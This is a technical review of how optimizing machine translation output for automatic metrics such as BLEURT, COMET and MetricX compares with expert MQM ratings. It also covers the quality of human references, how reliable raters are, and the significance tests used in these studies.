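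| *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (higher is better) | English to German | 95.66 | 96.20 | **97.04** | 39% |
| | English to Russian | 79.78 | 86.78 | **99.30** | 36% |

The human translation scored best in six of the eight comparisons. In those six, optimization closed 28% to 40% of the gap to the human translation, a narrow range given that the studies used different models, metrics and raters. In the two studies by Freitag and colleagues, the best optimized output still had about two to four times as many error points as the human translation in these comparisons.

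Raters found 11 major errors and no critical ones in the Russian human reference, compared with 134 major and 45 critical errors in the best optimized output. The German reference had a smaller advantage in major errors, with 67 against 109 for the tuned reranker, and it had twice as many minor errors (24 against 12).

### BLEURT scored MBR output above human translations

In every comparison here where the experts scored the human translation best, their ranking contradicts BLEURT's. Each BLEURT score below compares the output with a separate human reference.

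| Direction | Beam search | Human translation | MBR output | MBR error points relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, first experiment | 71.6 | 75.6 | **79.0** | 4.3 times |
| English to German, 2023 | 74.4 | 76.1 | **78.6** | 1.9 times |
| English to Chinese, 2023 | 61.9 | 63.5 | **67.2** | 1.9 times |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 65.8 | 69.6 | **70.2** | 2.0 times |

Both BLEURT and the experts scored the human translations higher than beam search output. BLEURT misranked only the output optimized for BLEURT.

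BLEURT scores and expert ratings differed most in the first experiment. The MBR output selected with BLEURT v0.2 scored 7.4 BLEURT points higher than beam search, while the human translation scored only 4.0 points higher. But experts gave the MBR output 1.661 MQM error points per segment, more than four times the human translation's 0.388. That was only 0.37 fewer than beam search, while the human translation had 1.64 fewer.

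Freitag and colleagues also scored two human translations against the 1,000 pseudo-references. The human translations averaged 68.0 and 67.7, compared with 73.9 for the MBR output. If they had been in the candidate pool, MBR decoding would usually have selected a machine translation instead.

Switching to another metric would not have reliably fixed the ranking. In the 2023 study, COMET20 also scored the MBR output above the human translation for English to German (61.9 against 59.0) and English to Chinese (44.1 against 42.7). For Chinese to English, it ranked the human translation higher (47.3 against 43.4), as the experts did. Outscoring a human translation on a metric is therefore poor evidence that an optimized system has reached human quality.

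### Poor references

In the first experiment, the German-to-English reference scored worse than all six machine outputs, including beam search. The researchers examined the ratings and confirmed that the human translation contained critical errors, in line with WMT's own human evaluation. Two years later, a new panel rated the same translation ahead of beam search and three of the six MBR settings, but still significantly worse than the best MBR output. The machine translations beat one flawed human translation, which is not enough to establish human parity.

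*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* reports a similar exception in its five-point ratings of talks translated into French, where three optimized outputs scored between 4.05 and 4.09 and the reference scored 4.00. The translation model was small, so it probably did not surpass a careful professional. On the other three datasets, the reference scored 0.18 to 0.48 points higher than the best optimized output.

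*REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) examined the human references in WMT's MQM data from 2022 to 2024. The 2022 English-to-German data include two references, which scored 0.64 and 0.91 (lower is better). The best machine system scored 0.79, so whether it beat a human depended on which reference the organizers compared it with. The best MBR output in that year's metrics task, selected with BLEU, scored 0.96, slightly worse than the weaker reference.

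Automatic metrics can also underrate a good human translation when the reference they compare it with contains a mistake. Kim and colleagues used chrF to score one of WMT's 2024 English-to-German references against the other, keeping only the 288 segments where raters had found no error in the translation being scored. Those segments averaged 59.9 where the other reference was also free of errors and 52.2 where it was flawed. Some of this drop probably reflects harder segments, because the QE metric CometKiwi also gave lower scores where the other reference was flawed.

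### Did Gemini overtake human translators?

Kovacs and colleagues found that their best ensemble scored better than the references in all six language pairs, but so did Gemini 1.0 Pro's greedy output, so metric selection was not necessary for this result. They suggested that either the references were poor or Gemini had reached human parity in these languages.

The breakdown by type of text supports the first explanation for Chinese to English. The reference scored better than greedy decoding on user reviews (1.73 against 2.28) and manuals (1.32 against 1.70), and better than the best ensemble on both. It scored worse overall because of the news texts (4.51 against 3.56 for greedy decoding). Most of that difference came from fluency errors (1.02 points against 0.29). A professional writing in their native language should not have three times as many fluency error points as a machine, so the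 news translations may have had little editing.

Kovacs and colleagues knew that WMT's original Chinese-to-English references were faulty and replaced them with references from another study. Kim and colleagues report that the originals ranked 12th of 16 in WMT's 2023 evaluation, scoring 4.86 against 2.10 for the best machine system.

Poor references are a less convincing explanation for the English-to-German result. In the 2023 WMT evaluation, the reference ranked first of 13, scoring 3.09 against GPT-4's 3.81 (lower is better). Kovacs and colleagues used the same test set and presumably the same reference, yet their raters preferred Gemini's greedy output to the reference. Gemini may have translated these texts better than GPT-4, or the two panels of raters may have applied different standards.

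The German reference scored worse than greedy decoding on news mainly because of accuracy errors (1.55 points against 0.65). Some of these may have been deliberate choices by the translator. Kim and colleagues found that raters had marked additions in every reference set they examined, about half of them as major errors. An added explanation can help the reader, but a rater may treat it as unsupported by the source.

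For the two African and two Indian languages, raters saw each sentence in isolation. If the translators worked from whole articles, wording that depended on earlier sentences could have looked wrong to the raters. The study doesn't test this.

### Evidence that models improved

WMT's results over several years provide better evidence that machine translations reached the quality of human references. The scores below are for English to German. The 2020 scores come from the study that established the MQM procedure, and Kim and colleagues calculated the others. Because the texts and raters differed each year, the ratio is more informative than the scores.

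| Year | Best human reference | Best machine system | Machine score divided by human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.75 | 2.02 | 2.7 |
| 2022 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 1.2 |
| 2023 | 3.09 | 3.81 | 1.2 |
| 2024 | 1.96 | 1.69 | 0.9 |

A reference ranked first in five of the six language pairs with annotated references in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three in 2024. Worse references could explain some of this change, but one bad translator could not have caused the 2024 result, because the data include two references and five systems beat both. For English to Spanish, the 2024 reference came eighth of 15, with a score of 0.55 against 0.12 for GPT-4 (lower is better). For Japanese to Chinese, it came second, with 1.38 against 1.25 for Claude 3.5.

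Metric optimization was neither necessary nor sufficient to beat a human reference that year. Tower-v2, which was optimized for metrics, scored 1.9 in both German and Chinese. That was roughly level with the better German reference (1.96) but worse than the Chinese reference, which Claude 3.5 beat with ordinary prompting.

### How to separate the two explanations

The Gemini study used only one reference per language pair, so its results can't show whether the model was strong or the reference was weak. A better test would have several professionals translate the same texts independently, with the full documents available, and a second professional revise each translation. The same raters would then mark errors in the original and revised translations, the model's greedy output and its metric-selected output, without knowing which was which.

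If the revised references ranked first again, the poor quality of the original references would explain the earlier result. If the greedy output still had fewer errors, the claim that the model had surpassed professional translators would be much stronger. Including the metric-selected output would show whether optimization had improved the translations. A third expert could also check the errors marked in the references to separate real mistakes from acceptable translation choices.

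### Comparisons in 2025 and 2026

No published MQM study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare a current model's ordinary output, its metric-optimized output and a carefully revised human translation. In the TranslateGemma evaluation, experts rated three models but no human translation. Popov and colleagues included human translators, and the best English-to-Russian systems may have surpassed them in accuracy but not in fluency. The Chinese-to-English news texts showed the opposite pattern, with the human translation losing mainly on fluency.

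Human references are also becoming less common. Ten language pairs in WMT's 2026 translation task had none. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues built substitutes for these pairs and six others (*In the Blind*, 2026). They had seven models translate 3,277 documents under various prompts, then chose among the results mainly with MetricX. An earlier version of their selector picked 154 documents that a language identifier labeled as the wrong language, so they added a penalty for such output.

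The machine translations selected as substitute references worked about as well as human references for ranking systems. On 1,363 segments that also had a human translation, chrF rankings of 30 systems had a rank correlation with human ESA scores of 0.83 using the substitutes and 0.82 using the human translations. These similar correlations do not show that the substitutes were equally good translations. Using the substitutes also seems to have biased the ranking toward GPT-5.5, which supplied 23% of them. GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score against the full set of substitutes but came eighth in the human evaluation.

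WMT's raters also scored the substitutes, using ESA. Translations the selector had kept from a frontier model scored within two points of the strongest competing systems, while those from a specialized open translation model scored 14 to 17 points below those systems. Harder documents don't explain the difference, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on both groups of documents (82.8 and 82.5).

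Metric bias may have contributed to these poor choices. TranslateGemma, whose training rewards included a version of MetricX, supplied 809 of the selected documents, more than any other model. But the specialized models may also have been weaker translators overall, and Kanojia and colleagues did not separate the two effects.

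## How did the gap between metrics and experts change as optimization increased?

Stronger optimization widened the gap in the most direct comparison available. Freitag and colleagues (2023) compared two versions of MBR decoding that differed only in how randomly they sampled candidates. The more random version had the larger BLEURT gain over beam search in three of four translation directions, but experts found only about a third to a half as much improvement in it as in the less random version. The test is imperfect because randomness also changes the quality of the candidates. No published study appears to have applied MQM to one system at several candidate pool sizes or stages of training, so it is unclear when further optimization starts to make translations worse.

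### Measuring the gap

A fair comparison measures both gains from the same baseline. Let $M$ be a metric on which higher is better, and let $E$ be the average number of MQM error points per segment. For an optimized output $o$ and a baseline $b$, the two gains are:

$$\Delta_{\text{metric}} = M(o) - M(b), \qquad \Delta_{\text{MQM}} = E(b) - E(o)$$

In the 2023 study, MBR decoding improved on beam search by 4.2 BLEURT points and 0.32 MQM points for English to German.

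Subtracting MQM scores from metric scores would give a meaningless number. An MQM point equals one minor error per segment, but a BLEURT point does not correspond to a fixed number of errors. Even within the 2023 study, larger BLEURT gains did not reliably come with larger MQM gains. MetricX is easier to compare with MQM because it predicts MQM scores, but panels of raters differ in strictness, so a MetricX point is still not equivalent to a point from a particular panel.

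Percentage changes can't measure the size of the gap either, because they depend on where each scale's zero is. TranslateGemma's MetricX score for English to German improved by 27% while its MQM score got slightly worse. This shows that the two scores moved in opposite directions, but not how large the gap was.

Metric gains and MQM gains can be compared in two ways without a common unit. The first is whether they have opposite signs, as they did in the weak-model test and when COMET-QE reranked raw samples. The second is how each changes when the same raters score a more strongly optimized version of the same system. If the metric gain grows while the MQM gain shrinks, the gap has widened regardless of the units.

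### Raising the temperature

The second comparison is possible because the experts in the 2023 study rated epsilon sampling at two temperatures. A higher temperature, written $\tau$, spreads the sampler's choices more evenly. After removing every token with a probability below 0.02, the sampler raises the remaining probabilities to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales them to add up to one. In the earlier example with four remaining tokens, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 changes their shares from 58%, 26%, 13% and 3% to 42%, 28%, 20% and 10%, so the least likely token appears about three times as often.

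The table shows the gains over beam search as the temperature rises from 1 to 2. The last column is the MQM gain divided by the BLEURT gain.

| Direction | BLEURT gain | MQM gain | MQM gain per BLEURT point |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 4.2 → 5.2 | 0.32 → 0.10 | 0.08 → 0.02 |
| English to Chinese | 5.3 → 7.0 | 1.16 → 0.37 | 0.22 → 0.05 |
| German to English | 1.6 → 1.9 | 0.36 → 0.18 | 0.23 → 0.09 |
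| Chinese to English | 4.4 → 4.3 | 0.59 → 0.23 | 0.13 → 0.05 |

The experts rated the output at the higher temperature significantly worse in all four directions (p = 0.001). They still rated it better than beam search in every direction, though the paper does not test whether those smaller gains were significant. The gap between BLEURT and the experts was largest for English to Chinese, where BLEURT rose by a further 1.7 points but the experts found 0.79 more error points per segment, equivalent to about four more minor errors in every five segments.

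Freitag and colleagues call this "reward over-fitting" and suggest that the high temperature may exploit weaknesses in BLEURT. COMET20, which was not used in the selection, fell as the temperature rose in three of the four directions, so it would have been a useful warning there. For English to Chinese, however, it rose from 44.1 to 45.1. BLEU fell in all four directions, but it had also fallen in earlier cases where experts found an improvement.

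The same pattern appeared more widely among the six sampling settings that the experts rated. In three of the four translation directions, the setting with the lowest BLEURT score received the best MQM score. In the fourth, Chinese to English, BLEURT ranked the settings much as the experts did.

These results are a problem for developers who tune their systems on the utility metric. Such tuning optimizes for the metric again, on top of using it to select translations. For English to German, a temperature of 2 had the highest BLEURT score of all the epsilon sampling settings the researchers tried. A team that relied on BLEURT would have chosen it and reduced error points by 7% compared with beam search, instead of the 24% possible at a temperature of 1.

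Temperature is an imperfect measure of optimization strength. Both versions chose from 1,024 samples, but the higher temperature widened the choice by making the samples more varied, and it probably also made them worse on average. The samples also served as pseudo-references, so the temperature changed what each candidate was compared against. At a temperature of 2, with sampling methods that lack the probability threshold, the selected translations scored between 45 and 70 on BLEURT, below the 74.4 of beam search. Bad candidates can evidently outweigh the benefits of selection even when translations are scored by the same metric used to select them.

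### Why selection inflates the score

A small statistical model separates the effect of choosing from more candidates from the effect of changing them. Suppose each candidate's metric score $S$ is the sum of its true quality $Q$ and an independent error $U$, and that both follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The score then has a variance of 2. If $a_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution, the candidate with the highest score has, on average:

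$$\text{score gain} = \sqrt{2}\,a_N, \qquad \text{quality gain} = \frac{a_N}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The quality gain is half the score gain because quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores. If a candidate scores four points above average, two of those points are likely to come from quality and two from error.

With 8 candidates, $a_N$ is about 1.42, so the score rises by 2.0 and quality by 1.0. With 1,000 candidates, $a_N$ is about 3.24, so the score rises by 4.6 and quality by 2.3. The metric's overestimate grows from 1.0 to 2.3, but the improvement in quality also more than doubles. A widening gap therefore doesn't by itself show that the extra candidates made the translations worse.

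In this model, each point of score gained brings half a point of quality, whatever the size of the pool. In the 2023 study, the MQM gain per BLEURT point fell by 58% to 76% when the temperature rose. If the candidates stay the same, stronger selection with independent errors cannot explain such a drop.

A change in the candidates could also explain the temperature results. Suppose the higher temperature increases the standard deviations of both quality and error from 1 to 1.2 and lowers average quality by 0.7. With 1,000 candidates, the selected translation's score rises from 4.6 to 4.8, while its quality falls from 2.3 to about 2.1. The greater variety raises the score more than it raises quality, even though the metric doesn't systematically favor bad translations. The results are compatible with the researchers' suggestion that selection exploits BLEURT's weaknesses, but they don't prove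 it. Expert ratings of randomly chosen samples at each temperature would show how much the candidates themselves had deteriorated.

The model's gains are relative to an average candidate, and in the model, selecting by score always improves on that average. The selected translation can still be worse than beam search output if average candidates are much worse, which may be what happened in the weak-model test. But adding more candidates of the same kind would reduce that shortfall. Larger pools can make translations worse only if some errors score higher than good translations.

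### When more candidates do harm

An invented example shows how this can happen. Most samples are ordinary and have a metric score of 70. One in ten is better, with one MQM error point fewer and a score of 80. One in a thousand has five more error points than an ordinary sample, but the metric gives it 85. Selecting the highest score produces these average gains over an ordinary sample:

| Candidates | Pools that contain a flawed favorite | Metric gain | MQM gain |
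|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1% | 5.8 | 0.53 |
| 32 | 3% | 9.8 | 0.78 |
| 128 | 12% | 10.6 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 13.2 | −2.79 |

Going from 8 to 32 candidates helps because it makes the pool much more likely to contain a good translation. Beyond 32, almost every pool already has one, and extra candidates mainly add chances to find a flawed translation that scores highest on the metric. The metric gain keeps rising throughout.

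Selection can do harm when the metric rewards a flaw, but if the metric merely fails to penalize it, the flaw only limits the gain. Suppose the metric gives the flawed translation 80, the same as a good one, and ties are broken at random. The flawed translation is then selected only about 1% of the time, even in very large pools, and the MQM gain levels off at 0.94.

### Wrong numbers and names

MBR decoding can help find a metric's blind spots because it searches many unusual translations for the ones the metric rates highest. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022) used it to examine COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. They trained small models to translate between German and English, sampled 100 translations of each sentence, and compared the ones selected by BLEU, chrF++ (a variant of chrF that also counts words) and two versions of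 COMET.

In one German source sentence, a musician left a band in 1970. The translation selected with chrF++ kept the year, but the one selected with COMET changed it to 1980. The researchers used software to flag mismatched numbers, then checked the flagged cases by hand. Confirmed errors affected 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with the 2021 version. Training the 2021 version to predict experts' MQM scores did not prevent these errors. In an automatic check of people's names, both COMET versions also did worse than beam search in both translation directions.

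A second experiment tested whether COMET itself was insensitive to these errors. The researchers changed one detail in a human translation and scored it against the same 100 samples as before. With the 2020 version, changing a random noun lowered the score by 0.232 on average, compared with 0.068 for a name and 0.037 for a number.

Replacing a single digit lowered the COMET score by just 0.011 points for English to German and 0.024 for German to English, while the scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by an average of 0.111. A candidate with a wrong year could therefore easily beat a correct one if COMET scored its wording higher.

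Poor pseudo-references were not the main reason COMET was less sensitive to changes in numbers than in nouns. When Amrhein and Sennrich altered beam search translations and scored them against two human references instead of pseudo-references, COMET became more sensitive to every type of change, but it was still about five times as sensitive to changes in nouns as in numbers.

An attempt to repair the metric added about 61,000 corrupted translations, with lower ratings, to its 640,000 training examples. The strongest penalty raised the number-matching score from 90.3 to 92.7 for German to English and from 89.1 to 90.2 for English to German, still below beam search's 95.9 and 95.7. The retrained metric agreed with human ratings about as well as before, which suggests that a metric's overall accuracy is a poor indicator of whether it has this weakness.

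These experiments provide strong evidence that COMET underestimated errors in numbers and names, but less evidence that it rewarded them. A wrong number still lowered the score slightly, so COMET seems to have been insensitive to these errors rather than biased towards them. That can explain why MBR decoding made more of them than beam search, since raw samples probably contain more wrong numbers and selecting with COMET did little to remove them. It does not imply that a larger pool of samples would make the errors more frequent. The main comparisons did not include a randomly chosen sample, which would have shown whether selection increased the errors or just left them in. No experts rated the output under MQM.

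### Errors that earn high scores

The clearest example of a rewarded error comes from the English-to-Icelandic test in *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, where CometKiwi gave the highest score to a mostly Chinese output for one sentence. With up to 64 candidates, the selected translation was garbled Icelandic, and its score rose slowly to 0.36. With 256 candidates, the selected text contained a long Chinese passage and scored 0.41. The score jumped to 0.80 only with the full pool.

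The same pattern appeared across the Icelandic test set. For every model except the largest, with 72 billion parameters, chrF++ fell substantially as the pool grew, while the neural metrics rose. Human raters did not assess the Icelandic output, but the larger pool plainly did harm, because text in the wrong language is a bad translation.

Invented content can also get a high score. For the sentence whose Korean translation XCOMET had overrated, which was about making gymnastics safer, Liu and colleagues also give MetricX scores for several faulty outputs. On MetricX's scale, where 0 is perfect, an English paraphrase scored −3.08 and the Korean translation scored −2.36. The best score, −2.05, went to a version in the correct language, Chinese, with an added clause about athletes being able to concentrate on training and competition. One example cannot establish how often such errors score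 best, but it does show that a metric can overrate outputs that are not gross failures.

### The missing MQM curve

The main MQM studies of selection each used a fixed number of candidates, so comparing their results would mix the effect of that number with the effects of different models, metrics and raters. The 2021 and 2023 MBR experiments varied the number of candidates, but they scored the smaller sets only with BLEURT, the metric they were optimizing.

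Freitag and colleagues found in 2021 that 8 random candidates were enough to beat beam search on BLEURT for English to German, and 13 for German to English. BLEURT scores were still rising at 1,000 candidates, and they expected more candidates to improve the output further. In 2023 they left human evaluation of smaller candidate pools to future work.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has added metric scores at intermediate levels of optimization, but not the matching expert ratings. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* reports English-to-Japanese human ratings only for a single sample and the best of 1,024, so they do not show whether the gain came from the first few candidates or the last several hundred.

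The study's automatic scores for English to Chinese suggest that the later gains were less dependable. This table splits the improvement into two stages. ReMedy is a metric trained on human preferences between translations. The MetricX figures show how far the error score predicted by MetricX fell.

| Metric | 3B model, 1 → 8 candidates | 3B model, 8 → 1,024 | 72B model, 1 → 8 | 72B model, 8 → 1,024 |
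|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| MetricX | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| ReMedy | 2.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| BLEU | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | −0.3 |

For the 72B model, 40% of the total gain in XCOMET came after the first eight candidates, compared with 11% for ReMedy. XCOMET is closely related to CometKiwi, which was used to select the translations, so the metric interference that Pombal and colleagues described could explain part of its continued rise. XCOMET may also detect real improvements that ReMedy misses. Expert ratings at eight candidates could test these explanations.

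Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026), in *When is more search useful?*, measured how the COMET scores of individual sentences changed as the number of candidates grew, using four small language models and up to 1,024 candidates. They defined a sentence's total gain as the improvement in its COMET score from one candidate to the full pool. With one of the models, about 60% of sentences had achieved at least 95% of that gain by 128 candidates, while the scores of the others continued to improve. In the MBR experiments, COMET both selected the translations and scored them, so the results show when COMET scores stop rising but not when quality stops improving, a limit the researchers acknowledge.

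COMET gains from MBR decoding were also larger for sentences where the translation model was less certain of its own greedy translation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.69. When CometKiwi selected the translations and COMET scored them, the correlations dropped to between 0.35 and 0.43. One explanation, based on the statistical model above, is that an uncertain translation model produces more varied candidates, and variety raises the best score whether it comes from differences in quality or from errors in the metric. Giving extra candidates to the sentences with the largest expected COMET gains might therefore also concentrate metric bias in them.

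Mrozinski and colleagues found that automatic scores for whole documents had not fully leveled off at 32 candidates, but their study had no human ratings.

Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) come closest to a human comparison across budgets in *Ladders in Chaos*. They had the language model Qwen3-32B translate each English text and then repeatedly asked it for a better version. Native speakers of five target languages compared pairs of translations for accuracy, fluency and style. The speakers preferred the second attempt to the first on all three, and they preferred the best of 30 attempts, as chosen by CometKiwi, to the first even more strongly.

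The annotators also compared this sequential method with choosing among 30 independent samples. The sequential translations were more fluent and had better style, but the independent ones were more accurate. MetricX did not reflect this trade-off, since it predicted fewer errors for the sequential translations (2.69 versus 3.01, averaged over six languages). COMET scored the independent samples slightly higher.

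These preferences suggest that a larger budget can help, but they can't be combined into a single curve, because the step from 2 attempts to 30 also introduced selection by a metric and each comparison used a different set of 100 source texts. The annotators were unpaid volunteers who chose the better translation without counting errors, so the results can't be converted into MQM gains.

Experts have rated translations from finished models, but no published study appears to have had them use MQM to rate translations from successive checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Liu and colleagues reported how often their model produced output in the wrong language before and after training with MetricX as the only reward. This comparison shows that the reward failed, but not when the decline began.

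Measuring how MQM scores change with the number of candidates would not require an unusually large study. In the first MBR experiment, translators rated seven versions of each text. A study of the same size could compare beam search, a random sample, and the translations selected from pools of 8, 32, 128, 512 and 1,024 candidates, while keeping the model, temperature and utility metric constant.

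## How reliable are the expert ratings?

The expert ratings are reliable enough to support the larger differences in these studies, but not the smallest ones. Most of the gains from MBR decoding with BLEURT are unlikely to be due to chance, as is the average gain from metric ensembles with Gemini 1.0 Pro. But when PaLM-2 replaced the model itself as the teacher in QE fine-tuning, the MQM score improved by only 0.014 points, or one major error in about 360 segments. TranslateGemma's two small losses in translation into German were 0.1 points each, or one major error in 50 segments. Professional raters often disagree about whether an error is major, or whether it is an error at all, so differences this small could easily be noise.

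### How much raters disagree

Freitag and colleagues used six professional translators per language pair for the 2020 WMT ratings. The average score each translator gave ranged from 1.69 to 2.45 for English to German and from 3.50 to 6.27 for Chinese to English. Some of the spread arises because the translators rated different sets of documents, but each had a similar workload and rated all ten versions of every document they received.

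The raters also differed in the kinds of error they marked. One German rater averaged 0.82 points for accuracy errors and 0.63 for style, terminology and similar errors, while another averaged 1.21 and 0.32. Selecting translations with a single metric tended to reduce style errors and increase accuracy errors, so the first rater would probably rate that change more favorably than the second.

Whole panels can differ even more. Both BLEURT experiments included the same German-to-English human translation, which the first panel scored at 0.447 and the second at 1.26.

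*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) measured how well raters agree on rankings of translation systems. It collected three MQM ratings for every translation by 15 English-to-German and 13 English-to-Chinese systems, almost 140,000 segment ratings in all. When two raters ranked the systems on a single document, their rankings had an average correlation of 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.40 means that the raters put 70% of system pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. When the rankings covered all the documents that both had rated, the correlations rose to 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese. Much of the disagreement therefore averages out over many documents, but one rater's judgment of a single document is weak evidence.

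### Why one rater should score every version

Suppose that rater $r$ scores system A and rater $r'$ scores system B. If each measured score is the sum of the translation's real error score $q$, the rater's strictness $s$ and a random error $e$, the measured difference is:

$$(q_A - q_B) + (s_r - s_{r'}) + (e_A - e_B)$$

If the same rater scores both systems, the rater's strictness cancels out when their scores are compared. In the 2020 German ratings, the strictest and most lenient raters differed by 0.76 points, three times the average improvement from the best Gemini ensemble. If each had rated a different system, two equally good systems could have received very different scores.

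To measure the benefit of using the same rater, Riley and colleagues simulated many small studies by drawing subsets of their ratings. For each design, they calculated how often a repeat study would put every significantly different pair of systems in the same order as the first. For English to German, giving all versions of a document to the same rater roughly doubled how often this happened, compared with assigning raters without restriction. The Gemini and TranslateGemma studies both used this design.

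The design doesn't cancel out a rater's preferences. For example, a rater who cares little about style will still undervalue a system that improves it. Only spreading the documents over several raters reduces this effect.

A second rating of each translation would help too, but it costs as much as rating another text. In the simulations, rating a full set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. Kovacs and colleagues list using one rater per translation as a limitation of the Gemini study, but it was a reasonable way to spend a fixed budget. The main drawbacks are that nobody can calculate how well their raters agreed, and that individual examples, such as the invented stock shortage, depend on one person's judgment.

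### The designs and their significance tests

This table compares five of the main studies with the 2020 ratings that established the procedure. A dash marks a figure missing from a study's description of its human evaluation.

| Study | Raters per language pair | Segments per pair | Raters per segment | Document context | Significance test for MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues, 2020 ratings | 6 | 1,418 or 2,000 | 3 | Yes | – |
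| Freitag and colleagues, first MBR experiment | 4 or 5 | – | Averaged, number not given | Yes | Permutation, p = 0.001 |
| Freitag and colleagues, 2023 sampling study | 4 to 7 | – | Averaged, number not given | Yes | Permutation, p = 0.001 |
| Finkelstein and colleagues | 9 | – | Averaged, number not given | Yes | None reported |
| Kovacs and colleagues | – | 400 | 1 | WMT texts only | Paired t-test |
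| *TranslateGemma Technical Report* | – | – | 1 | Yes, up to 12 sentences | None reported |

A permutation test starts from the idea that if two systems are equally good, swapping their labels should make no systematic difference. It works as follows:

1. Calculate the difference between the two systems' average scores.
2. For each document, toss a coin and swap the two systems' scores if it lands heads.
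3. Recalculate the difference, and repeat the shuffle many times.
4. Count how often a shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one. That share is the p-value.

Riley and colleagues used 500 shuffles and always swapped a document's segments together. Segments from one document share a rater and a topic, and a mistranslated name can recur throughout, so the segments are not independent evidence.

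A paired t-test uses the difference $d_i$ between the two systems' scores on each segment $i$. With an average difference $\bar{d}$, a standard deviation $s_d$ and $n$ segments, the test statistic is:

$$t = \frac{\bar{d}}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

Values of $t$ beyond about 2 are significant at the 0.05 level. The best Gemini ensembles improved the score by 0.25 points on average. If the differences had a standard deviation of 3 points, a figure invented for illustration, the 400 segments from one language pair would give a $t$ of 1.7, which is not significant. The 2,400 segments from all six pairs would give 4.1, which is significant at the 0.001 level. In the study, too, the overall improvement was clear but most results for individual pairs were not significant. A nonsignificant result for one pair is therefore poor evidence that selection had no effect.

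The ordinary t-test also treats segments as independent. If each document had ten segments and the differences within a document had a correlation of only 0.1, the true standard error would be 38% larger than the test assumes. Results in the Gemini study that were close to the 0.05 threshold might then no longer be significant.

TranslateGemma's results are harder to assess because they are reported without significance marks or the number of segments. If each language pair were a coin toss, a model no better than Gemma 3 would still win at least seven of ten pairs about 17% of the time. The case for a real improvement therefore depends on the size of the gains as well as the number of wins.

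Both kinds of test estimate how much a result depends on the choice of texts, but not on the choice of raters. The larger set of ratings from 2024 partly checks the effect of the raters, because it included the MBR outputs from WMT's 2022 metrics task. In the original English-to-German ratings, the outputs selected with BLEU, COMET-20 and BLEURT-20 scored 0.96, 1.08 and 1.11. With three raters per translation, they scored 1.05, 1.18 and 1.17. BLEU kept most of its lead, but the other two changed places. The two sets of ratings may overlap, so the check may not be fully independent.

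### How many errors do raters miss?

In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley and colleagues tested whether raters find more errors on a second pass. Their WMT 2023 news data had 247 Chinese-to-English segments translated by 16 systems and 100 English-to-German segments translated by 13, with a human reference counted as one of the systems in each case. Three professional translators first rated every translation. For each document, one of them then revised their own annotations, and the other two revised each other's. They could delete, change or add errors, and did not know who had made the original annotations.

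The table gives the results as a percentage of the errors marked in the first pass.

| Change | Chinese to English, own marks | Chinese to English, another rater's | English to German, own marks | English to German, another rater's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 10.9% | 25.3% | 10.2% | 20.9% |
| Changed | 7.8% | 12.8% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Added | 30.1% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 54.6% |

If the raters' revisions of their own work were all correct, they had missed about a quarter of the errors in Chinese to English and almost a third in English to German on the first pass. They added more errors when revising other people's annotations, but some of those additions probably reflect different standards rather than oversights.

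Raters also made mistakes in the second pass, when they revised existing annotations. The researchers planted false major errors in one document per language pair, and raters left 13% of them unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. One German rater left 79% unchanged. Still, revision brought separate raters closer together. For English to German, they agreed on which of two translations was better, or that the two were tied, 57% of the time before revision and about 65% after both sets of annotations had been revised.

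Missed errors don't necessarily change which translation scores better. If raters miss a quarter of the error points in every version, a real difference of 0.25 shrinks to 0.19 but keeps its direction. Uneven misses are more serious because they can create a false difference. Suppose two outputs both deserve 1.5 error points, and raters miss 20% of the points in one and 30% in the other. The scores would be 1.20 and 1.05, a difference larger than either gain from QE fine-tuning. Errors may be easier to miss in fluent text, which would favor output optimized for metrics that reward fluency, but none of these studies measured this.

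Missing context can also hide errors. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) argues that raters who see isolated sentences cannot detect errors that are apparent only from the surrounding text. Raters in the Gemini study had no document context for the African and Indian languages, so they could have missed invented details like the stock shortage. If so, the study may have underestimated the harm from single-metric selection in those languages.

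### Would different weights change the results?

MQM scores also depend on how much worse a major error is than a minor one. The 2020 ratings show how a different weight can reverse a ranking. From Chinese to English, the system from OPPO had 0.88 major errors per segment, counting a non-translation as five, and 0.81 points for minor errors. THUNLP's system had 0.92 major errors and 0.75 minor points. These are the scores with three different weights, calculated from the published major and minor scores except for the middle row, which gives the published totals:

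| Weight of a major error | OPPO | THUNLP | Better system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.69 | **1.67** | THUNLP |
| 5 | **5.20** | 5.34 | OPPO |
| 10 | **9.63** | 9.97 | OPPO |

The order changes at a weight of about 1.5, so OPPO leads over most of the range from 1 to 10 that Freitag and colleagues tested. Few people would consider a reversed meaning only 1.5 times as bad as an awkward phrase.

Some results in the optimization studies don't depend on how much more a major error counts than a minor one. When COMET-QE alone chose the German translations in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, the increase in major errors exceeded the total number of minor errors in any machine output, so the reranked output scores worse under any scheme that counts a major error at least as much as a minor one.

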